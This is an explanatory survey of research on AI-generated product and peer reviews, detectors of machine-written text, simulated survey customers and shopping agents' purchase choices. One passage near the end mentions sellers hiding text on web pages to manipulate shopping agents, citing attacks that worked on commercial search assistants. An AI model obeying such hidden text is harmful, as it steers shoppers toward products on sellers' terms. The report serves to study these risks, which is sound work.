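Travel sites and shops use recommender systems to predict what each customer will like. Ziv and colleagues built one that predicts how many stars a guest will give a hotel. The basic version knows only which guests gave which hotels how many stars. The other versions also read recent reviews by the guest and recent reviews of the hotel. The measure of error was:

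RMSE = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

| Reviews the system could read | RMSE |
|---|---|
| None | 1.154 |
| Human | 1.014 |
| Rewritten | 1.029 |
| Ratings-only | 1.052 |

Human reviews reduced the error by 0.140 stars. The rewritten reviews achieved 89% of that reduction. The ratings-only reviews achieved 73%, even though they contained nothing in the guest's own words. This is probably because they included the guest's separate scores for cleanliness, service and so on, which the basic system was not given. If so, much of the benefit came from those scores rather than from the writing.

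The source of the training reviews mattered more than the source of the reviews the system was given later. A system trained on human reviews did just as well on ratings-only reviews (1.011, where lower is better) as on human ones. A system trained on ratings-only reviews did worse on both ratings-only reviews (1.052) and human reviews (1.041). A platform that is filling up with AI-generated text therefore has good reason to keep its older human reviews for training.

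All the AI-generated reviews in this experiment were based on ratings from real guests, so the results apply to customers who get help with their writing and to platforms that fill gaps with generated text. A seller who makes up a customer also makes up the rating, which would presumably do more damage.

### Fewer questions and fewer feelings

AI-generated peer reviews, like those at ICLR, also differ from human ones in what their sentences do. Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, trained software to sort the sentences of conference reviews into five types:

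| Type of sentence | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 73.5% | 84.6% |
| Question | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Suggestion | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Expression of feeling | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| None of these, such as a heading | 7.2% | 10.6% |

A second program scored how subjective each sentence was, from 1 to 5. On the scale it used, "The paper is a joy to read" is highly subjective because it depends entirely on the reader's taste, while a remark that higher values might speed up a calculation is much less subjective. Scores varied more within human reviews than within model-written ones.

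SAGE gives each review a suspicion score based on its sequence of sentence types and subjectivity scores, without using the reviewed paper. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.957, which means that a randomly chosen AI-generated review gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human one 95.7% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

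The results are less impressive when a conference has to choose a cut-off for acting on the scores. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, SAGE catches about 47% of the AI-generated ones. With 1,000 reviews of each kind, it would wrongly flag 10 human reviews and miss about 530 AI-generated ones.

SAGE is more useful when combined with another detector. Sem-Detect compares a review's claims with those in model-written reviews of the same paper. After a simple adjustment, it caught 87.4% at the same cut-off. Adding SAGE's score raised this to 98.5%, so the two must pick up different signs.

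SAGE relied slightly more on sentence types than on subjectivity scores. When Freijedo Aduna and colleagues scrambled the sentence types and retrained the detector, its AUROC fell to 0.836, compared with 0.860 when they scrambled the subjectivity scores. Relying on sentence types could make SAGE easy to fool, since a reviewer can tell a model to include more questions. The AI-generated reviews in the test came from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also didn't test whether SAGE wrongly flags people who write in English as a second language, a known fault of other detectors.

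### Can people spot a fake product review?

Product reviews are much shorter than peer reviews, so readers have less text to judge by. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested people with 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, half of them real Amazon reviews and half written by ChatGPT o1.

To make the fake reviews realistic, the researchers first studied thousands of real ones, which averaged about 30 words and were full of misspellings. Then they told the model to vary the length, use slang and capitals occasionally, and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They also told it to include something like a personal memory, to suggest that the writer had used the product.

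The 288 participants were British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each read all 50 reviews, along with details of the products, and labelled each review real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes.

They reported an average confidence of 67, much higher than their accuracy justified. People who were more confident or knew more about language models did no better than the rest, but younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose slowly during the test and levelled off at around 51.5%.

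People relied mainly on the star rating, and they distrusted enthusiastic reviews. The higher a review's rating, the more people judged it fake, whether or not it was. The rating therefore had a correlation of −0.72 with the share of people who recognised a real review as real, and 0.75 with the share who recognised a fake review as fake.

In this test the habit worked against people, because the real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the fakes 3.9. It might help a little on a site where fakes are mostly positive, but it makes people especially likely to believe fake complaints.

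### Models as detectors

Meng and colleagues gave the same task to seven leading models of early 2025, three times each. The models' published accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. The lowest figure, for Google's Gemma 3, looks wrong because the model's detailed results imply about 43%. If so, DeepSeek-R1 did worst, at 38%.

Most of the models usually classified reviews as real, and Grok-3 did so every time. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, identified one of them in 75 attempts. Overall, the models caught about 9% of the fakes, far fewer than people did.

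The models seemed to treat length and detail as signs that a review was real. They recognised long real reviews much more accurately than short ones (accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with word count), but they also mistook long fakes for real reviews more often than short ones, and a seller can easily ask for a longer fake.

This was a hard test with only 25 fakes, all written by one model with elaborate instructions. Fakes made with less effort might be easier to spot, and readers on a real site can also check a reviewer's other reviews. The seven models were general chatbots given a simple instruction, so the result is weak evidence about software built to detect AI-generated text.

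### Why a near-perfect detector can fail

Purpose-built detectors can get extraordinary scores. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, had six models write 78,724 reviews of businesses and trained a detector to tell them from human reviews on Google Maps. On reviews it hadn't seen, it reached an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 combines two measures:

- precision, the share of flagged reviews that really are AI-generated;
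- recall, the share of AI-generated reviews that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and one that flags only a single obvious case has perfect precision but poor recall. A score of 99.98% means that this detector raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no cases.

But the approach performed worse on RAID, a collection of AI-generated and human texts that includes Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

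A detector learns whatever separates the two sets of text it trains on, and some of those differences come from how the researchers built the sets. Schäfer and colleagues used 50 prompts, and their published example instructs the model to use phrases like "It made me feel...". A detector could learn to look for that phrase. It would then score very well on the test reviews, which came from the same prompts, but miss reviews from a seller who worded the prompt differently. Schäfer and colleagues don't show that their detector used this shortcut, but a score of 99.98% on text from the same source can't rule it out.

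News articles are also very different from restaurant reviews, so failing on them should be of little concern to Google. SAGE's failure is more concerning because it occurred on the same kind of text SAGE was trained on. Freijedo Aduna and colleagues trained one version on each of two collections of peer reviews. The version trained on Sem-Detect's collection reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on other reviews from that collection but 0.797 on the other collection, where it caught 5% of AI-generated reviews at the 1% cut-off. The version trained on the other collection fell from 0.957 on its own collection to 0.721 on Sem-Detect's. The researchers suspect that SAGE had learned a fixed template that the models followed in only one of the collections.

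Sellers can change models and prompts at any time, so a detector's score on a new collection of reviews better predicts how it would perform on a shopping site.

### How many Amazon reviews are AI-generated?

The most specific estimate comes from Pangram, which sells AI detectors and benefits if people think the problem is serious. The company ran its detector on 30,000 Amazon reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products and classed 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-generated with high confidence (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*).

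Of the AI-generated reviews, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human reviews. In an article for TechRadar, Spero, who runs Pangram, gives slightly different figures for the human reviews (56% and 21%). The article also reports that the AI-generated share varied by type of product, from 5.2% for baby products to 1.7% for garden products.

A low rate like 3% is very sensitive to false positives, the human reviews that a detector wrongly flags. The share of reviews it flags is:

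share flagged = (share AI-generated × share of those caught) + (share human × false-positive rate)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI-generated reviews. The table shows how many there would really be if it flagged 909 out of 30,000.

| False-positive rate | True share of AI-generated reviews | Flagged reviews that a person wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 3% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 32% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 65% |
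| 3% | almost none | 99% |

A detector that wrongly flags 3% of human reviews could produce Pangram's result on a site with no AI-generated reviews. Spero gives no false-positive rate for Amazon reviews. Pangram's tool had no false positives on ICLR's reviews from 2022, but those were much longer. The company could measure the rate by running the detector on Amazon reviews from before 2020, where every flag would be a mistake.

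The star ratings provide a rough check on how many reviews were wrongly flagged. If those reviews were typical human ones, 22% of them would give one star. Only 10% of all flagged reviews did, so at most 45% of flagged reviews (10/22) could be mistakes, and the true share of AI-generated reviews would be at least 1.7%. This check fails if the detector tends to mistake enthusiastic people for models, which is quite possible, since models' reviews are more enthusiastic than people's.

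Spero also reports that 93% of the AI-generated reviews ("fully or partially" AI-generated, according to the TechRadar article) had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, and concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. Judging that requires knowing what share of human reviews have the badge, which Spero doesn't say. If 93% of them have it too, the badge doesn't help tell the two apart. If 99% do, AI-generated reviews are seven times as likely to lack it.

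A paid reviewer can have the badge, and so can an ordinary customer who asked ChatGPT to turn some notes into a review. Bazaarvoice's survey suggests that enough customers use AI this way to account for all of Pangram's 3%. The FTC's rule doesn't ban honest AI-generated reviews, though Spero calls AI-generated reviews illegal.

### What happened on Trustpilot when new models came out

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) did not use detectors. They reasoned that if people use models to fake reviews, the reviews should change just after models become cheaper or better.

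The researchers started with 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. They found ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices for developers, released a model, or did both. They compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after it, using about 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies in total.

Ratings could change in those weeks for unrelated reasons, such as Christmas deliveries. To allow for this, Lerman and colleagues used Trustpilot's verified reviews, which are much harder to fake, as a comparison:

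effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

Suppose one-star reviews rise from 35.0% to 35.6% of unverified reviews, and from 5.0% to 5.2% of verified ones. The effect would be the difference between the two rises, 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 percentage points. The actual calculation also allowed for differences between companies and between calendar weeks.

The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points among unverified reviews, relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. These changes are small. The rise in one-star reviews amounts to roughly one extra in every 300 reviews. Unverified reviews already averaged about one star lower than verified ones.

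The effect was strongest three to five days after the announcement and then faded. It came mainly from the four dates on which OpenAI released a model without cutting prices. The dates with only price cuts showed no clear effect as a group. One of them, 1 March 2023, showed an effect on its own, but OpenAI also first offered ChatGPT's model to developers that day. So better models seem to have mattered more than lower prices.

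There were also signs of bursts of unverified reviews. About three days after the announcements, a company was slightly more likely to get between 20 and 99 of them in a single day. Such days are very rare, and the increase was too brief to show up clearly in the average for the week.

### Attacks on rivals or missing praise?

Lerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that businesses used the new models to attack competitors. A fake complaint is harder to trace than fake praise, because any rival could have written it, while praise clearly benefits the business reviewed. A convincing complaint also needs specific details, which better models are better at inventing. The drop in ratings was clearest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. This pattern fits that explanation, because a few complaints can badly hurt a small company, and taking even a small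 share of a large company's customers is worth a lot to a rival.

But one-star reviews can make up a larger share of the total without increasing in number. Suppose a company has 100 unverified reviews, in roughly the mix that the published averages suggest: 35 with one star, 55 with five stars and 10 in between.

| | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| A rival adds one one-star review | +0.64 points | −0.54 points |
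| One five-star review disappears | +0.35 points | −0.45 points |
| Result on Trustpilot | +0.34 points | −0.46 points |

The Trustpilot result seems to reflect a loss of positive reviews more than an increase in hostile ones, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure and both may have happened. Relative to verified reviews, the numbers of one-star and five-star unverified reviews both fell very slightly, so there was no clear rise in one-star reviews. But Lerman and colleagues don't rely on these counts, because the numbers of verified and unverified reviews were already following different trends before the announcements.

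Unverified reviews also didn't become more similar to each other, although we would expect them to if models were writing more of them. But a change of one review in 300 may be too small to increase similarity noticeably.

Trustpilot's filter could explain the missing praise, because it removes suspected fakes before anyone can collect the data. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Suppose businesses post 100 fake five-star reviews and 20 fake one-star reviews. If the filter catches 95% of the five-star fakes and half of the one-star fakes, 5 five-star and 10 one-star fakes remain. Most of the visible fakes are then attacks, even though businesses posted five times as much praise.

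The filter might also have become stricter when new models came out, and removed some honest five-star reviews. Lerman and colleagues think this is less likely, because a general change should have affected companies of all sizes and wouldn't produce short bursts at particular companies, but they can't rule it out.

The timing could also be a coincidence. Most of the evidence comes from a few dates, and anything else that made unverified reviewers more negative across the site in those weeks would have produced the same pattern. The study is good evidence that unverified reviews changed after some model releases, but much weaker evidence of who caused the change or why.

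BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility* reports that Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, 91% of them automatically. According to 9colonne, an Italian news agency, it removed 4.5 million in 2024, or 7.4% of all reviews posted that year. TechInformed reports that automatic removals rose 53% from 2023 to 2024. The 73% increase in total removals from 2024 to 2025 could mean more fakes, better detection or more reviews overall. The totals don't show how many of the fakes a model wrote, or how many were positive.

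Some fake praise still gets through. The British consumer group Which? bought five-star reviews from a broker, and they appeared on Trustpilot, though slowly.

The Amazon and Trustpilot studies measured different things, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. Pangram looked for text that reads like a model's, which includes reviews by honest customers who used a model to help them write. People who bother to polish a review may also be happier than average. Lerman and colleagues looked for sudden changes in ratings and did not try to identify AI-generated text.

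The Trustpilot method would also miss most of what Pangram found. If 93% of AI-generated reviews on Trustpilot were verified, as on Amazon, most would fall in the comparison group of verified reviews. A wave of glowing verified reviews after a model release would then make the unverified ones look more negative. However, the verified ratings barely moved.

Sellers' incentives also differ between Amazon and Trustpilot. Shoppers on Amazon buy from the seller's own product page, so praise there directly helps sales. Sellers may well praise themselves on Amazon and attack each other on Trustpilot. To find out, researchers would need the reviews that each site removed as well as the ones it kept.

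## Simulated customers, review summaries and shopping agents

Fake reviews are passed off as customers' own, but companies now also use models openly in customers' place. These models answer surveys about products that aren't on sale yet, condense thousands of reviews into a paragraph, and choose products for shoppers.

### Asking a model to play the customer

Before a company launches a new toothpaste, it usually shows a description to a few hundred people and asks how likely they are to buy it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). A simulated customer is a model that answers in their place. The researcher gives it a persona, such as a 45-year-old woman on a tight budget, then shows it the description and asks the same question.

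Maier, Rismal and colleagues at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive tested this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had answered questions about ideas for personal care products, and gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a persona matching each respondent on details such as age and income.

When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. But the models' occasional 2s and 4s mostly went to the right products, so their average ratings still ranked the products fairly well. Prompting the models to use higher ratings brought the spread slightly closer to that of people's ratings but made the ranking worse.

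Maier and colleagues therefore let the model answer in its own words, such as "I might try it if the price came down", and converted the answer to a rating afterwards. They wrote a reference statement for each rating, from very unlikely to buy to very likely. Software turned each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the model's answer was to each one. This gives a probability for every rating:

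chance of a rating = (similarity to its statement − lowest similarity) / (total of these differences for all five ratings)

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68. Subtracting the lowest, 0.60, leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Dividing these by their total, 0.25, gives probabilities of 0% for a 1, 8% for a 2, 20% for a 3, 40% for a 4 and 32% for a 5, so the average rating is 3.96. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would be almost equally likely, because even opposite statements about buying something have similar embeddings.

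| | Similarity to the spread of human ratings (1 = identical) | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, own words | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, number | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini, own words | 0.80 | about 90% |
| Gemini, own words, no persona | 0.91 | 50% |

Correlation attainment is a ratio of two correlations, not a measure of accuracy. The researchers randomly split each survey's respondents in half and measured how well the two halves' average ratings correlated across the 57 products. They then divided the model's correlation with one half by that figure. If the halves correlated at 0.7, for example, an attainment of 90% would mean the model's correlation was 0.63. Attainment can also exceed 100%. By the same square-root rule as for the NeurIPS committees, a perfect model in this example could reach a correlation of about 0.84, which is an attainment of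 120%.

The result is still impressive, because the human averages were all close to 4.0 and there was little difference between products to detect. A conventional statistical model, trained on half of the surveys and tested on the rest, reached only 65%.

The version without a persona produced ratings with the same average as people's and the most human-looking spread, but it rated nearly everything favourably and was much worse at telling products apart. A company that checked only whether the ratings looked realistic would have picked the worst version.

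When given personas, the models rated unattractive products lower than people did, so simulated customers don't always overrate products. But the researchers had adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They also suggest the method worked because the models had learned from many online discussions of oral care. Even a perfect match would only reproduce what people say they would buy.

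### The average customer and the individual

Suppose half of shoppers would give a kettle a 5 and half would give it a 1. A model that answers 3 for every shopper gets the average right but is off by two points on each individual rating. The manufacturer might then drop the kettle as mediocre, even though half the market would gladly buy it.

Digital twins are meant to predict individuals. Developers give a model one real person's answers to many questions, then ask it how that person would answer new ones. Early results looked good. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a social survey, while personas with only demographic details scored 0.74. A score of 1 means predicting people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do.

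In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, comparing people's answers with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average gap between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. They also calculated the correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

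| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is much less impressive when random answers get 63%. The extra personal information improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. For example, if two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4, their demographic personas might both answer 3, while their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins are in the right order, but each is one point off, just as the personas are.

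On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from surveying eight people (1 / 0.35² ≈ 8). Correlations were also lower on questions that called for a positive or negative evaluation, as a product rating does. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the best version of GPT-4.1.

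Although digital twins vary too little from person to person, demographic personas can exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer questions from two large surveys of attitudes and values. Among real Americans, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, it explained up to 67%. Anyone who used the simulated answers to choose which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in 50–72% of cases. More capable models didn't solve the problem. These surveys weren't about products, but a marketer who uses personas to decide whether a kettle appeals more to students or pensioners could make the same mistake.

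### Too positive, or just too similar?

Simulated customers are biased in different directions in different tests. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a test of simulated website users, the most common answer was the highest or second-highest rating, whatever the question. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), simulated answers clustered around the middle of the scale and lacked the strong opinions that people gave. Both tests found less variety in simulated answers than in real people's, so lack of variety seems to be the more consistent fault.

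Language models have often overestimated what people would pay. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 valued a laptop's built-in projector at about three times what people did, though GPT-4o's estimates were similar to people's. The paper also points out that a simulated panel can have the wrong mix of customers or misrepresent how those customers would answer. Giving pensioners' answers more weight helps if the panel has too few pensioners, but not if the model overstates what pensioners would pay.

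In a commercial test in 2026, the research group Strat7 found the same problem with prices when it compared 3,000 people with simulated respondents from two suppliers. According to Research Live's *Synthetic data survey responses ‘significantly different’ to humans, finds study* (2026), the headline results differed by two or three percentage points, but the simulated respondents generally gave prices 16% higher. Fully simulated respondents also put prices in an illogical order 68% of the time, which is like calling a £30 kettle "expensive" but a £25 one "too expensive". Strat7 advises caution about using them for new brands.

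New products are difficult to test on simulated customers because the model may have little information beyond the seller's description. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) showed 94 Indian women three sunscreen concepts and asked why they would or wouldn't buy each one. Models playing similar customers often repeated the selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her skin, but a simulated customer may count the same ingredients as a reason to buy because the advertisement presents them that way.

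The researchers then tested whether the reasons helped to predict the women's ratings. In 30 cases, predictions based on the women's own reasons were off by an average of 1.28 points out of 5. The error rose to 1.76 without any reasons and to 2.28 with simulated ones. The test was small, used cases chosen for their difficulty, and was run by researchers at a startup. Still, the simulated reasons made the predictions worse than using no reasons, and a company reading them could easily have mistaken its own advertising for customer feedback.

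### How a summary can amplify fake reviews

A review summary is based on what customers wrote, so it should be better at picking up their complaints. But if some of the reviews are fake, the summary can give them more influence than they would have in an average rating.

Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, studied the review summaries that Amazon introduced in August 2023. Amazon's software first finds keywords that many reviews mention. It then checks whether each mention is positive or negative and works out an overall verdict for each keyword. Finally, a small language model turns the keywords and verdicts into a paragraph, so a review that mentions none of the common keywords doesn't affect the summary.

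This favours fake reviews because they tend to resemble each other. Owners write about whatever happened to them, while people paid to praise a product tend to mention the same general merits. Here is a made-up set of ten kettle reviews:

| Reviewer | Stars | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Four fake customers | 5 each | Fast and attractive |
| Owner 1 | 4 | Fast |
| Owner 2 | 3 | Ugly |
| Owner 3 | 4 | Quiet |
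| Owner 4 | 2 | Lid sticks |
| Owner 5 | 2 | Handle gets hot |
| Owner 6 | 1 | Leaks |

Suppose the software keeps any theme that appears in at least three reviews. It keeps speed and appearance, which have five mentions each, and produces a summary such as "Customers like the kettle's speed and design." It leaves out the lid, the handle and the leak, which have one mention each. Fake reviews make up 40% of the reviews but 80% of the mentions of speed and appearance. They also raise the average rating to 3.6 stars, from 2.7 among real owners, but readers can at least infer from that rating that some people were unhappy.

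The real effect seems to be much smaller. In a collection of older Amazon reviews, Zhai and Ching found that 50% of likely fakes mentioned a common theme, compared with 42% of other reviews. At those rates, if 40% of all reviews were fake, fakes would make up about 45% of the reviews that mention a common theme. The fakes were also longer, at 61 words against 45, which gives them room to mention more themes.

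Zhai and Ching then examined 16,921 current products. Reviews mentioned Amazon's keywords 0.74 times on average for products whose reviews the website RateBud had marked as less credible, compared with 0.40 times for other products. RateBud's grades take the text of reviews into account, so they may partly reflect how alike the reviews sound. A second comparison, by seller, avoids this problem. Amazon rarely if ever buys fake reviews, and reviews of products it sells itself mentioned the keywords 0.33 times on average, compared with 0.45 times for other sellers' products.

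The summaries for Amazon's own products were also less positive than those for similarly rated products on the same page of search results, by the equivalent of 0.07 stars. This gap disappeared for products above about $100. That fits the explanation, because sellers usually refund the price to people who write fake reviews, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products.

After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products with less credible reviews improved by about 20% relative to those of other products. That is surprisingly large for such a small difference in tone, so something else may have contributed, although the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

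Every statement in such a summary can be accurate, since many reviews do mention the kettle's speed. Software that was better at finding common themes would therefore make the bias worse. AI-generated reviews, even those posted by honest customers, may get extra weight in the same way because they resemble each other more than human reviews do.

### What shopping agents choose

Unlike a review summary, a shopping agent can make the buying decision for the shopper. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can buy things through accounts the user connects. The company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune.

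This removes a check that shoppers say they rely on. In a January 2026 survey for the marketing firm Omnisend, 93% said they double-check AI recommendations before buying, according to Digital Commerce 360. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) proposes a partial replacement, in which a second model checks whether the product information settles the shopper's stated concern. If not, the agent has to request confirmation.

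In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what agents buy. The shop displayed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four, and the agent had to choose one for a typical person. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected the agent's choice.

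The agents sometimes missed an obviously better choice. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time. They made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

The researchers described the agents' choices with a standard formula from economics. Each product gets an attractiveness score, *U*, and:

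chance of choosing a product = e^U / (sum of e^U for all eight products)

Amazon's "Overall Pick" label added 1.897 to a product's score with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which multiplies the odds that the model chooses it by e^1.897, or about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to 43%. The table shows the effect of three changes on such a product.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
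|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Much of the agents' behaviour was sensible. They preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, and were slightly wary of advertising. But because they respond so strongly to a difference of a tenth of a star in a product's rating, sellers have a strong reason to buy fake reviews.

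A product's position on the page is harder to defend as a reason for choosing it. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still had favourite positions when they received a plain list instead of a page. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. People also favour products near the top of a page, and the study had no human group for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

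Agents could also concentrate sales on fewer products. Claude chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. None of the three ever chose certain staplers. Human shoppers have varied tastes, so some would probably buy those staplers, but a popular agent could apply the same preference to millions of purchases. Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to the agents. When a model rewrote one product's description this way, the product's share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, although most individual rewrites had no clear effect.

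### How much a sales claim is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much sellers can influence a model's choice. They showed models two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one description. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happens when it costs $110 and the other product costs $100, the sentence is worth a 10% higher price.

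With this method, the values of six types of added wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Simple choice rates don't show these differences, because at equal prices the models chose the product at least 95% of the time with any of the six.

Some of these sentences might be useful evidence if they were true. A coffee machine that 10,000 people have chosen may well be better than one that nobody has bought, but the agent could not check the claim. Wording also mattered when the facts were the same. Saying that nine out of ten buyers keep a product, rather than that one in ten returns it, had one of the largest effects on price. Most of the sentences had little or no effect on Jev, the specialised judging model, but the strongest claims about popularity did affect it. The test used GPT-4o and other older language models, so the exact values may not apply to today's agents.

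Some sellers may go further and hide text on a page to manipulate the agent. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which such attacks worked on commercial search assistants. As more sellers used the attacks, the assistants recommended every product less often.

An assistant can also influence a shopper who makes the final choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. People were much more likely to choose sponsored e-books when an assistant tried to persuade them than when they used ordinary search results. But the persuaded group wasn't significantly less likely to keep the book when offered a dollar instead, so the experiments don't show that persuasion left people with books they valued less.

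### When a customer is still needed

Simulated customers seem most useful for familiar products and rough comparisons. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) reports that simulated shoppers' purchases came close to real households' records. The mix of product types differed by 0.017–0.018, while the households' own mix changed by 0.012 over time on the same measure. This is the developer's own test, and the simulated shoppers were given the households' usual products and typical basket size. They could therefore do well by repeating past purchases, which doesn't help predict demand for a new kind of product.

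Even supporters accept this limit. The consulting firm BCG recommends simulated panels for testing price changes and marketing claims, but says they can't replace traditional research for a radically new product. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends them for generating ideas and trying out a study cheaply, but not for estimating what percentage of consumers hold a given opinion.

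A company with forty slogans could reasonably use simulated customers to choose ten, then test those on real people. The second test should catch any bad slogan that gets through, but nobody will notice a good one that the model rejected. Similarly, letting an agent choose toothpaste risks little, but a bad choice of washing machine could be expensive for years.

A simulated customer can't discover that a new kettle leaks after a month. A shopping agent can't either, but it buys the kettle for a person who can, and who may then write a review. However, purchases by agents make sales figures less informative. If an agent buys a kettle because 10,000 customers chose it, the count rises to 10,001 for the next agent, even though no additional person has compared the kettle with others.

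## Ways of correcting a model's verdict, and how well they work

A correction that fixes one fault may not fix another. In the five-product example, subtracting 2 from every score corrected the lenient Judge A but couldn't correct Judge B, which recommended everything.

### Offsets and percentiles

Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's scores, estimated from a sample of human scores, corrects leniency only if the model scores too high by about the same amount each time. For the twelve models that marked Brazilian school essays, this removed about a sixth of the typical error.

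To use percentiles, which require no human scores, the user has the model score many similar items and looks only at where each one ranks. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) explains why this suits research articles. Models that rate articles from 1 to 4 mostly give scores near 3, so a score of 3.05 means almost nothing by itself. But if 3.05 is higher than 90% of the other articles' scores, the model has rated that article unusually highly.

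Langfeldt and colleagues tested this on 58 articles from an information science department at the University of Sheffield, whose staff had already rated them privately. Two versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The averages correlated positively and moderately with the staff's ratings.

Percentiles can't restore differences that the model's scores don't contain. When Gemini read the articles as PDFs, 1,657 of its 1,740 scores were exactly 3. The other 83 averaged fewer than two per article, so an article's rank typically depended on one or two unusual scores out of 30.

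The ranks may also reflect how good an article sounds. The models did about as well with only the title and abstract as with the full text, which is why Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores guesses rather than evaluations. A percentile also depends on the comparison group, so the best of 50 bad business plans is still in the top 2%.

### When one pass mark fails

A judge can rank items almost perfectly and still apply a pass mark unfairly. Suppose a model scores a good and a bad kettle review in two languages, and 6 is a pass:

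| | Good review | Bad review |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 4 |
| Hindi | 9 | 6 |

The model ranks the better review first in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the bad Hindi review passes, because the model scores reviews of the same quality 2 points higher in Hindi.

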